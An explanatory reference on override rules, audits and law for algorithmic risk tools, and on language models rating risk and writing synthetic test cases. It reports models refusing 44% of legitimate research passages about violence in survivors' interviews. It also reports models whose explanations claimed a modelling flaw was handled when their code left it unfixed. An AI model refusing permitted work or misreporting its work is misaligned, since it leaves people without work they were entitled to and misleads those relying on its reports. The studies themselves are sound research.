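A tool can be accurate on average and still give low scores to an unusual kind of case. This may have happened in MASAI, where radiologists with the tool found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the other group), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could also be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues consider whether lobular cancers tend to get lower scores, but note that an earlier study did not find this.

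A software update can also change which cases are misrouted. In the Norwegian evaluation, the older version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. An agency that updates its tool should therefore restart its checks, even if the threshold stays the same.

Some cases get no score. The tool that de Vries and colleagues tested could not process 10.4% of the scans it received, and a software fault kept 29% of women's scans from reaching it. The rule has to cover these cases, and the safe choice is full human review, as in MASAI.

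A simple random sample is poor at detecting misrouted rare cases because it contains so few of them. If one in 200 closed reports concerns a family that has just moved to the county, a sample of 300 will include about one or two. These families' scores may be low only because the county has no records on them. To check, the agency could investigate 50 such families, chosen at random from a few years of reports, in addition to its general sample. If five of the 50 families turn out to have a child in danger when the scores implied one, reports on newly arrived families should go to a person whatever the score.

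## What do override policies and laws require, and how is their use monitored?

Agencies that let staff override a tool usually set conditions for doing so. The table compares the main conditions for six tools in use and one prototype.

| Tool | Who may depart from it | Direction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spanish police (2019 protocol) | Officer | Upward only | Officer sees more danger than the calculated level reflects |
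| IPIC, UK immigration enforcement | Official | Accept or reject | Explanation for rejecting |
| LS/CMI, offender assessment | Assessor | Both | Evidence and a recorded rationale, in under 10% of cases |
| VPRAI, Virginia bail hearings | Pretrial officer | Both | Written justification to the court, in at most 15% of cases |
| Allegheny County tool, child protection | Hotline worker | Both | Supervisor's approval to close a flagged report |
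| Credit scores, US banks | Loan officer | Both | Refused applicants can get specific reasons |
| AllotNet, humanitarian aid (prototype) | Reviewer | Both | The software may not reject anyone itself |

### Which way can staff override?

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level. In 2024, Spain's Ministry of Equality listed five levels, from no detected risk to extreme risk, each with its own police measures.

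The 2019 protocol let officers raise the calculated level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the level unchanged in about 95% of cases. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) replaced the 2019 protocol on 30 June 2025. Its changes include alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could lead to more serious or lethal violence.

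A rule that lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is far worse than protecting one who is safe. But a wrong answer on the questionnaire can push the level too high, so officers need a way to correct the answer. Otherwise they will spend time on a woman who is safe and have less time for others.

Banks can override a credit score by approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off (a low-side override) or refusing one who scored above it (a high-side override). They can later check only whether the low-side overrides were right, because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. US lending rules (Regulation B) entitle refused applicants to specific reasons, which for a high-side override must come from the staff's own assessment.

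### How often can staff override?

The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) is a successor to the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, one of the sentencing tools described earlier. Its publisher, MHS, explains the override rules in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*. Under the manual, assessors should override the calculated risk level in fewer than 10% of cases, have reasonable evidence for each override and record their reasons.

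Actual override rates vary widely. In a Quebec study that MHS cites, assessors overrode the risk level for 650 of 15,744 people (4.1%), and 76.5% of those overrides were upward. Another study found override rates of 35% for sex offenders and 15% for other offenders, both above the manual's limit.

In Quebec, low-risk people who were serving sentences for violent or sexual crimes and had a negative attitude, such as being intimidating or controlling, were ten times more likely than others to have their risk level raised. Assessors may have raised it so that these people would be supervised more closely.

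An agency can let staff order closer supervision without changing the risk estimate. Auditors can then tell whether an assessor thought a new offence was more likely or only that it would be more serious. MHS similarly recommends treating a person's problems instead of raising the risk score.

US federal probation policy names certain groups, including sex offenders and people with severe mental illness, for whom officers can override the risk level set by the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Officers can also override it at their own discretion. MHS cites research finding that most overrides raise the risk level in settings that include federal probation.

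Virginia caps overrides at 15%, and *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes how staff get around the cap. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there complete the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) before a bail hearing and send the judge its recommendation. An officer who disagrees can enter a different recommendation and justify it in a short paragraph.

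Officers can also describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their report without entering an override. This may persuade the judge, but it doesn't count towards the 15%. Some officers change the inputs. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between two recommendations, "I will go back and play with it", to see whether different answers about employment and drug use changed the result. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

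Other overrides had more to do with blame than risk. One officer recommended against bail for people charged with rape even when the tool recommended release, so that a judge who released them would have to take responsibility.

### Why asking for reasons only when staff disagree favours the tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. The tool applies rules that include or exclude cases with certain features. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that officials accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either.

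Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. It quotes legal representatives who say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The LS/CMI and VPRAI rules also require reasons only when staff disagree, as did Kentucky's bail law.

Suppose an official considers a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection equally bad, and assigns each a loss of 1. If no explanation is required, the official should reject every recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. If rejecting requires a written explanation, and writing it adds a loss of 0.2, rejecting is worthwhile only when the recommendation has more than a 60% chance of being wrong. The official will therefore accept recommendations that have a 50% to 60% chance of being wrong.

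Having to explain overrides in writing takes extra effort, which can be useful if staff override too readily. MHS recommends caution and written reasons because research has found that overrides tend to make risk assessments less accurate. But the requirement may deter a busy official with a good reason to override as much as one with a bad reason.

It also leaves auditors with little information about acceptances. If an official only clicks "accept", the record doesn't show whether they read the file.

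An agency can make rejecting a tool's recommendation no harder to explain than accepting it by asking for an equally short entry in both cases, such as the fact that mattered most. If that takes too long, the software could ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases and tell the official before they decide.

### A tool that may not refuse anyone

In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes restricting the tool rather than the staff. AllotNet ranks households for humanitarian aid and builds a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the cases, can veto the tool's proposals and sets the weight of each criterion. Nowak has trained it only on invented data, so its effect on real reviewers is unknown.

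A household far down the queue may still get nothing if the money or the reviewers' time runs out first. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to identify the poorest 29% of households. In rural areas it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. If reviewers worked through only the top 29% of a queue ranked this way, more than half of those households would never get a review.

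A ban on automatic rejection therefore needs a further guarantee, such as a deadline for someone to review every case. If there are too few reviewers for that, they should at least check a random sample from the bottom of the queue.

### What EU and UK law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has several exceptions. A separate directive places similar restrictions on police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

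*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws and other official documents and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions. Most of the tools in this reference already leave the final decision to a person, so these restrictions may not affect them. An agency could also try to avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every result without looking at it. To prevent this, EU guidance requires oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

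SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced credit scores, while banks decided who got a loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank whose staff often approve low-scoring applicants for good reasons would have some evidence that the score was not the real decision.

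Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than the earlier law, but people must be able to contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

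According to Green, under ICO guidance from 2020, which predates the Act, a person who has merely "rubber-stamped" the result is not meaningfully involved, and reviewers should weigh the tool's recommendation alongside all other relevant information.

The Home Office maintains that IPIC does not make automated decisions. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025, challenged the use of personal data in IPIC and a second tool. Whether an official's involvement is meaningful depends on what they do before accepting a recommendation. Without a record of why officials accept recommendations, neither side can easily prove its case.

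The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22. Its Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight among the requirements for developers of high-risk systems, along with record-keeping under Article 12.

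High-risk uses include recruitment, migration management, credit scoring and public authorities' decisions about benefits. Nowak notes that the benefits category covers an aid organisation only if it acts on behalf of a public authority.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a new law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

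Article 14 leaves most details of an override rule to the agency, including who must approve an override and what reasons are acceptable. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

### Can oversight requirements make things worse?

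Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Agencies adopt a tool because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He considers catching mistakes harder than making the prediction unaided, and cites research in which people overrode algorithms mostly when they should not have.

Override rules may make a poor tool look safe enough to use even if people cannot do what the rules require. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

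Oversight can also shift blame onto the staff who use the tool. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest a man, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to use it.

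Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. If an agency would not trust a tool without frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. He opposes both leaving decisions to the tools and banning governments from using them altogether.

Green's conclusion may be too general. He acknowledges the Allegheny County study, in which workers resisted many wrong scores. Later trials in Colorado child protection and Swedish breast screening suggest that people with a tool can do better than people without one, although neither tested whether staff reliably caught the tool's mistakes.

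Improving the tool also can't help when a relevant fact, like the hospital stay that explained the missed hearing described in the first section, isn't in any database.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply to Green in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept that people often fail to notice errors and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the tool produces a result, while Gaube and colleagues also include developers who look for declining performance across many cases and compliance officers who can order changes. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

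This is close to Green's proposal, since both give the institution more responsibility. It is also more realistic about what people can notice. A radiologist may be unable to tell that one score is too low, but an analyst who compares 10,000 scores with later diagnoses may find that the scores are too low for a whole group of patients.

### What to log and what to audit

To monitor decisions this way, an agency needs a log of every case, including those where staff agreed with the tool. The log should include the tool's inputs, version, score and recommendation, as well as who made the decision, when and why. If someone changes an input, the log should keep both the old and new values. Otherwise, an officer who changes the inputs until the tool gives the desired recommendation will appear to agree with it.

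Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a year, of which 5,000 are overrides. Auditors examine 100 randomly chosen overrides and conclude that 40 were wrong. They also examine 100 of the 45,000 acceptances and find five in which staff should have overridden the tool. These results suggest about 2,000 wrong overrides and 2,250 wrong acceptances a year, so an agency that audited only overrides would miss more than half of the errors.

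The 95% margin of error for the share of overrides that were right is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. With a sample of 400 and the same result, the margin would be about five points. The estimate for acceptances is also rough. Five errors in 100 cases are compatible with anything from about 700 to 5,000 wrong acceptances a year.

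Auditors can check whether the fact behind an override was true and whether the policy accepts it as a reason. They can also ask a second reviewer to decide the case without seeing the first decision. They cannot tell from a single outcome whether an override was right. Testing whether overrides predict outcomes requires many more cases and is subject to the selective labels problem.

Auditors should analyse upward and downward overrides separately. The next table uses the earlier child protection example, where failing to protect a child in danger is ten times as bad as a needless investigation. It assumes that 60 of every 100 overrides in each direction are right.

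| 100 overrides | Right | Wrong | Loss avoided | Loss caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward (investigate) | 60 | 40 | 600 | 40 |
| Downward (close the report) | 60 | 40 | 60 | 400 |

The upward overrides do far more good than harm, while the downward ones do the opposite. With these losses, upward overrides are worthwhile if more than 9% of them are right, but downward overrides are worthwhile only if more than 91% are.

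Overrides can also differ by group. MHS cites a study of young offenders in Quebec that found assessors were more likely to raise the risk level of Black youths than of white youths. An agency can check for such differences by comparing override rates between groups among people with the same score, then comparing how accurate the overrides are in each group. If auditors sample 100 overrides from each of two groups and about half are right, a difference in accuracy of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

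Comparisons between individual staff are even less certain. Suppose 20 workers each get 60% of their overrides right overall, and auditors check 20 overrides from each. By chance alone, the highest-scoring worker would probably have about 16 right and the lowest-scoring about eight. At most, these results could help a supervisor decide whose cases to look at more closely.

### Why a target override rate is a poor measure

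An override rate is much easier to calculate than the share of overrides that are right, so managers may be tempted to set a target for the rate. Official guidance conflicts on whether it should be high or low. Green reports that EU and UK guidance treats very frequent agreement with the tool as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives agencies a reason to want more overrides. The LS/CMI manual and Virginia's cap encourage fewer overrides.

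The right number of overrides depends on how often the tool is wrong in ways that staff can recognise. Suppose an office has an override target of 10%. If staff should override only 3% of recommendations, they must make at least seven wrong overrides per 100 cases to meet the target. If they should override 20%, they must accept at least ten wrong recommendations per 100 to meet it.

A target also doesn't measure whether overrides are good or bad. Two offices could each override 10% of recommendations, but one might be right in nine of every ten overrides and the other in only three. Staff can also meet a limit without changing their behaviour, as the Virginia officers did when they wrote notes to the judge or changed the inputs. Improving the tool should lower the override rate, so a fixed minimum could make staff reject recommendations that have become more accurate.

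The override rate is more useful as a warning. If it suddenly doubles, the tool may have a software fault, or new staff may have misunderstood the rules. If it falls almost to zero, staff may have stopped reading the files. Auditors can look for the cause by examining a sample of recent cases. The Home Office is right not to set targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations, but it would still need to audit both acceptances and rejections to know whether officials were reviewing the recommendations properly.

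## Can language models rate risk, or write realistic cases to test a tool?

An agency needs experts to audit decisions, and it needs cases with known answers to test a tool. Both are scarce, so an agency may consider using language models instead. A model can read a case file and rate the risk, or write an invented ("synthetic") case for testing a tool or training staff. Skill at one of these tasks is poor evidence of skill at the other, just as a novelist who can write a convincing violent husband may not be able to tell which real husbands will be violent.

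### Models and experts rate ten invented offenders

The HCR-20 guides trained assessors in judging a person's risk of violence using 20 factors: ten historical, five clinical, and five about managing future risk. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) asked three criminologists certified in the HCR-20 and three language models to rate ten synthetic cases from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The models were the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024.

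The models' scores averaged 3.4 and the experts' averaged 2.8. Even the most lenient model averaged 3.2, higher than the strictest expert's 2.9. The models also agreed with each other more than the experts did (intraclass correlation of 0.79 versus 0.56).

The models cited past violence much more often than the experts did. In one case, an expert noted that the man had controlled his impulses better over the past six months, while Claude treated his history of violence as a sign that he would be violent again. The models also recommended intensive treatment more often and a gradual return to the community less often.

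Farber later clarified in a correction that the models had received only general instructions, not the HCR-20 manual, so they and the experts were not applying the same instrument. The published breakdown of scores also contains an error, because it puts 15% of the experts' 30 ratings, or 4.5 ratings, in the lowest category.

The pilot cannot show whether the models were too harsh or the experts too lenient, because the offenders are invented and there are no reoffending outcomes to compare with the ratings.

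### Why consistency is not accuracy

Raters can agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake. Suppose three experts each classify 70% of cases correctly as high or low risk, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them agree on only 58% of cases. But when one expert is wrong, the other two often outvote them, so the majority is right 78% of the time. If three models also each classify 70% correctly but make the same mistakes, they agree on every case, and their majority is still right only 70% of the time.

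Different companies train their language models on much of the same text, so the models may well share mistakes. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views independently.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap between consistency and accuracy can be. The study used 100 transcripts of real conversations from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four of the service's psychologists rated each transcript on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors. The researchers then ran a language model on the same items 30 times for each set-up and took the majority answer.

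The next table gives results with the model's randomness turned off. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The last two columns show how many transcripts the model and the experts both put at each level, out of all the transcripts the experts put there.

| Experts' rating | Agreement among experts | Model's agreement with itself, no examples | Found by model, no examples | Found by model, given examples |
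|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.96 | 93% | 50% |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.96 | 25% | 42% |
| High | 0.63 | 1.00 | 5% | 48% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 1.00 | 6% | 31% |

Without examples of how to answer, the model was perfectly consistent when judging which transcripts were high or very high risk, but it missed almost all of those that were. It rated about half of the transcripts that were above low risk as low risk. Giving it examples helped, but it still found fewer than a third of the very-high-risk transcripts.

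The study's statistic for agreement between the model and the experts is misleading here. It was 0.75 at the very-high level without examples, possibly because the calculation pooled four experts' ratings with 30 identical ratings from the model. If a quarter of the transcripts were at that level, Cohen's kappa for the same results would be about 0.09.

The model did best on concrete facts, such as whether the person heard voices, and poorly on judgements such as hopelessness. Its reasoning could also contradict itself. In one transcript, its output included the person's confirmed plan for suicide but ended with the conclusion that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

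Thomas and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a small, openly available model that was already old when the study appeared, so the error rates should not be applied to current models. The distinction between consistency and accuracy applies to any model.

### Newer models and a detailed rubric

Models do better when clinicians spell out what to look for. VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. It rates the chatbot's conduct, such as whether it asked about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis number, not how likely the user is to attempt suicide.

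In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians and a language model rated each conversation with the same detailed rubric. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

The model's agreement with the clinicians' majority view does not show that it was more reliable than a clinician, because a majority view filters out individual slips and is easier to agree with than a single colleague. When Bentley and colleagues treated the model as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. The four models they tried as judges caught 77% to 85% of the responses that clinicians considered potentially harmful. All the clinicians and researchers worked for one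 company, Spring Health, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 current models on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The best scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk. Nearly all recognised risk and responded appropriately, but their scores for asking follow-up questions ranged from 22 to 93. A model that doesn't ask whether someone has a plan or is alone may never get the facts it needs to rate the risk.

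Clinicians themselves found it hard to rate severity, and pairs of them gave the same rating for suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Vowels and colleagues also point to earlier research in which clinicians predicted later suicide attempts better than chance but missed many of them. A model that matched clinicians perfectly would miss those attempts too.

### What happens when the yardstick is a real outcome

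Studies that compare language models' predictions with real outcomes are harder to find, and the results so far are not encouraging. In the Dane County test described earlier, a language model did worse than the judge. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally did worse than conventional models and people at predicting reoffending. It also cites a more hopeful result from Lee and colleagues, who improved a model's predictions of housing placements by training it on summaries of outreach workers' notes.

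The pilot study *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared three language models with human decisions in 150 parole cases. As a benchmark, those decisions have the same weakness as expert ratings.

An agency could instead ask a language model to write the code for a conventional risk tool. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on such tasks. In one, the tool had to predict what would happen to a child if the agency closed the report. The records also included children the agency had helped, who may have been safe only because of that help. One remedy is to build the tool from closed reports alone, which works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

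Without guidance, none of the six older models dealt with this problem in the child welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their attempts. In 57% of their attempts, the newer models' explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it, so someone who read only the explanation could easily think that the tool was sound. When the prompt specified the prediction target, the assumption and the method, almost every attempt across the tasks was correct.

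### How models write cases

The simplest way to produce a test case is to list the facts that should vary, choose a value for each and ask a model to write the case. A designer might set the person's age, the kind of risk, its severity and how openly the person talks about it. This gives precise control, but the case contains only what the designer thought of and whatever the model adds.

Real records can supply more of the detail. Farber's ten cases, for example, followed patterns in real clinical files, and criminologists reviewed the drafts.

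People who have been through a crisis can also provide material for test cases. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* turned participants' accounts into anonymous vignettes, 78 about substance misuse, 52 about suicide or self-harm and 50 about domestic violence. Such accounts can include details that no designer would invent. But participants know how the crisis ended, and may describe it more clearly than they could have at the time. The researchers also gave the vignettes a standard structure and length, which makes ratings easier to compare but removes some of the disorder of a real file.

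### Worked case: messages in abusive relationships

*ConVAWG* is a collection of 6,171 invented chat conversations about violence against women and girls. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built it from 200 scenarios, using GPT-5.2 at each stage of the writing.

For each scenario, the software starts with a short description of a victim and retrieves similar cases from 410 Domestic Homicide Reviews, the official UK inquiries into deaths caused by a partner or relative. It adds legal definitions of the crimes and follows national statistics on victims. The model writes an outline and turns it into a dated series of events, which come closer together as the danger grows. It then writes the messages people might have sent around each event. An assault appears only indirectly, for instance, and the victim may mention it to a friend the next day. A final step makes some of the abuser's messages more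 hostile.

Six women rated the conversations, on average, 4.59 out of 5 for sounding human and 4.57 for the realism of the scenario. Lyu and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the collection could predict which real online discussions would turn into personal attacks. The best AUC was 0.64, so what the models learned from the invented conversations applied to real ones, but only weakly.

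Neither check compares the messages with those of real abusive couples. Every review in the source material also concerns a death, but most abusive relationships do not end in homicide, so a tool developed on these scenarios might predict steady escalation too often. Lyu and colleagues restrict the collection to research and exclude its use for decisions about real people.

### Worked case: patients who reveal risk gradually

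K-Bench uses 200 patient descriptions that draw on accounts from lived experience and are designed to vary across 122 features, including past trauma, sources of support and how readily the patient discloses information. GPT-4o plays the patient in a conversation of up to 20 turns, so the risk can emerge gradually.

To check realism, Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a mental health chatbot. They converted short passages into numbers that represent meaning and measured how far apart the real and simulated passages were. The two sets overlapped substantially.

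However, the real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the researchers could compare them only with simulated patients who were not at risk. The check therefore gives no direct evidence about the 160 at-risk patients, who are the reason for the test. Simulated patients could also use similar wording to real people but reveal facts in a different order or leave out different things.

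### What synthetic cases can test

Synthetic cases are most useful when the right answer doesn't depend on what later happens to the person. An agency can write two versions of a case that differ in one fact and compare the scores. Changing a mother's name should not affect the score, but changing "he pushed her" to "he strangled her" should raise it. A points-based formula hardly needs this test because anyone can read the points, but nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way.

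The agency should edit the fact directly, because a model asked to rewrite the case may change other details too. It also needs many pairs, since a language model can score the same case differently each time. If repeated scores for one case vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, a single pair could easily differ by a whole point by chance. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 0.2.

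Synthetic cases can also include combinations that rarely appear in the records. K-Bench includes patients with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence all at once, and most models scored slightly lower on them than on patients with one risk. A child protection agency could test a tool on a family with no history and a new report of a serious injury, a combination that the Colorado score might miss.

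It is easy to test how a tool handles missing data in the same way. The agency deletes a fact and checks whether the tool reports a gap or treats the fact as absent. Allegheny County's software read some facts about families as zero. The county could have found the fault before it affected real families by running a few invented families with known histories through the live system and comparing the scores with a hand calculation.

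For training, an agency can plant an error in an invented case, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, and see whether staff find it. Staff may behave differently if they know nobody is at risk. The five clinicians in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* knew that every journal entry they rated was synthetic. Mixing well-disguised invented cases with real closed files would reduce this problem.

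An agency that uses synthetic cases to choose between suppliers should keep the cases secret. Vowels and colleagues publish K-Bench's methods and scores but not its patient prompts, because developers could otherwise tune their models to the test.

### What synthetic cases leave out

A set of invented cases has whatever base rate its designer chose. Four in five K-Bench patients are at risk, which is useful for testing but far from what most services see. Real cases also have an artificial base rate if researchers select them to balance the categories, as Thomas and colleagues did. When given examples, their model identified 31% of the very-high-risk transcripts and wrongly rated 8% of the others as very high risk. If a quarter of transcripts are very high risk, 56% of the model's very-high-risk ratings are correct, but this falls to 7% if only 2% of transcripts are very high risk and the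 error rates stay the same.

Synthetic cases have no true outcomes. A designer can write that a man attacks his partner a month later, but a tool that predicts the attack has only matched the designer's beliefs about which men are violent. No number of such cases can show whether harm occurs in 10% of the real cases that a tool scores at 10%.

Models are also poor at imitating how people withhold or contradict facts. In VERA-MH, each simulated user had instructions about how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. Their ratings of risk matched the intended level more often, 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't, clinicians nearly always saw less risk than intended. Clinicians also found the simulated users repetitive. A tool that does well on such users may do worse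 with a real, frightened woman who changes her story.

Invented cases cannot show whether a caseworker's unrecorded information justifies overriding the tool. A designer can easily invent a fact that only the caseworker knows, such as the return of a violent former partner, but the invented case contains no evidence about the fact's likelihood ratio. If the designer makes the private fact decisive in every case, staff who override will look more skilful than they are.

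### What models dropped from survivors' interviews

Basing cases on real accounts helps only if the model takes in the whole account. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, using interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC area. The researchers had two small Llama models label the themes in each passage, a task known as coding, and compared the results with codes from three human readers.

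The models refused 44% of requests on average, leaving up to 65% of some men's accounts unread. Descriptions of the shootings triggered the most refusals, although the prompts explained that the work was research. The models almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even where the speaker did not mean it as an insult. They also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central to the original study.

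Set-ups that refused more passages did not score noticeably worse, so the missing passages did not show up in the overall results. The best set-ups matched all 11 of the human readers' final themes, but only by producing thousands of codes, most of which matched nothing the readers had noted. One set-up focused too heavily on features of the men's dialect, such as their use of "get" and "like", and after the researchers grouped its codes, none matched a human theme.

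Larger or newer models may refuse less often and understand dialect better. But a model that summarises case files could make the same kind of error, and passages about violence are the most likely to be left out. A risk score based on the summary would be too low for the people in most danger, and synthetic cases based on it would be too mild. An agency should log every refusal and have a person read the passage.

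### When one model writes, rates and judges

The last problem arises when the same model does several of these jobs. The table shows who did what in the three largest projects described here.

| Project | Wrote or played the person at risk | Model judges | People who also rated conversations | Comparison with real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 | GPT-4o and three others | Six clinicians | None |
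| K-Bench | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Six clinicians | 50, none involving risk |
| ConVAWG | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 and three others | Six annotators | Online discussions, not abusive couples |

Suppose a language model writes test cases in which people at high risk usually say so. Of these people, 95% state their intentions outright and 5% only hint. A tool based on the same model recognises 95% of the outright statements and 30% of the hints, so it catches 92% of the invented high-risk cases. If 40% of real people at high risk only hint, the tool will catch just 69% of everyone at high risk. A judge based on the same model could inflate the test result further by marking the hints as low risk, which would count the tool's misses as correct.

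Using a different model as judge helps only if it doesn't miss the same errors. Lyu and colleagues found that ConVAWG still scored highest when they left out the GPT-5.2 judge. But all four judges may have given scores that were too high. When GPT-5.2 wrote conversations without ConVAWG's planning steps, the judges gave them an average of 5.00 out of 5 for depicting the crimes accurately. Human annotators, who rated a smaller set, gave them 3.80.

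VERA-MH shows weaker signs of a similar problem. GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians was 0.92 when it judged conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot and 0.71 when the chatbot was Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most on the GPT-4o conversations, so those may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues still advise against having a model judge itself.

For VERA-MH and K-Bench, researchers compared the judge's ratings with those of clinicians. This can reveal the judge's mistakes, but the clinicians were rating invented conversations. If real people hint more than simulated people do, clinicians who read only simulated conversations won't see the difference.

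Real cases avoid this circularity because the model did not decide what they contain. The correct answers must also come from outside the model, either from recorded outcomes or from experts who have not seen its ratings. A modest number of cases can be enough. If the true detection rate were 69%, an estimate from 100 real high-risk cases would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, small enough to show that the 92% from the invented cases was too high.

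Privacy is the usual reason for testing a tool on synthetic cases, but an agency can use its own closed files without releasing them. Zhu and colleagues kept the survivors' interviews on university computers by using models small enough to run there. Closed files lack what staff knew but did not write down, so an agency can learn how staff use that knowledge only by studying them as they decide live cases.

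## Can simulated people stand in for the people who use a risk tool?

Language models can simulate patients in a test, so an agency might also use them to simulate its staff. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer or decide as a particular kind of person would, such as an experienced caseworker who sees a score of 18 and wants to close the report. If simulated caseworkers reacted to scores, warnings and override rules as real ones do, an agency could compare several rules in a day instead of running a trial for years.

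### Predicting the results of survey experiments

The strongest favourable evidence comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. For each experiment, they gave GPT-4 the material the real participants saw and prompted it to answer as a range of Americans would. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions to predict each treatment's effect.

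GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experiments' real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data.

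GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. The economist Steve Bickley, in a commentary on the study, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*

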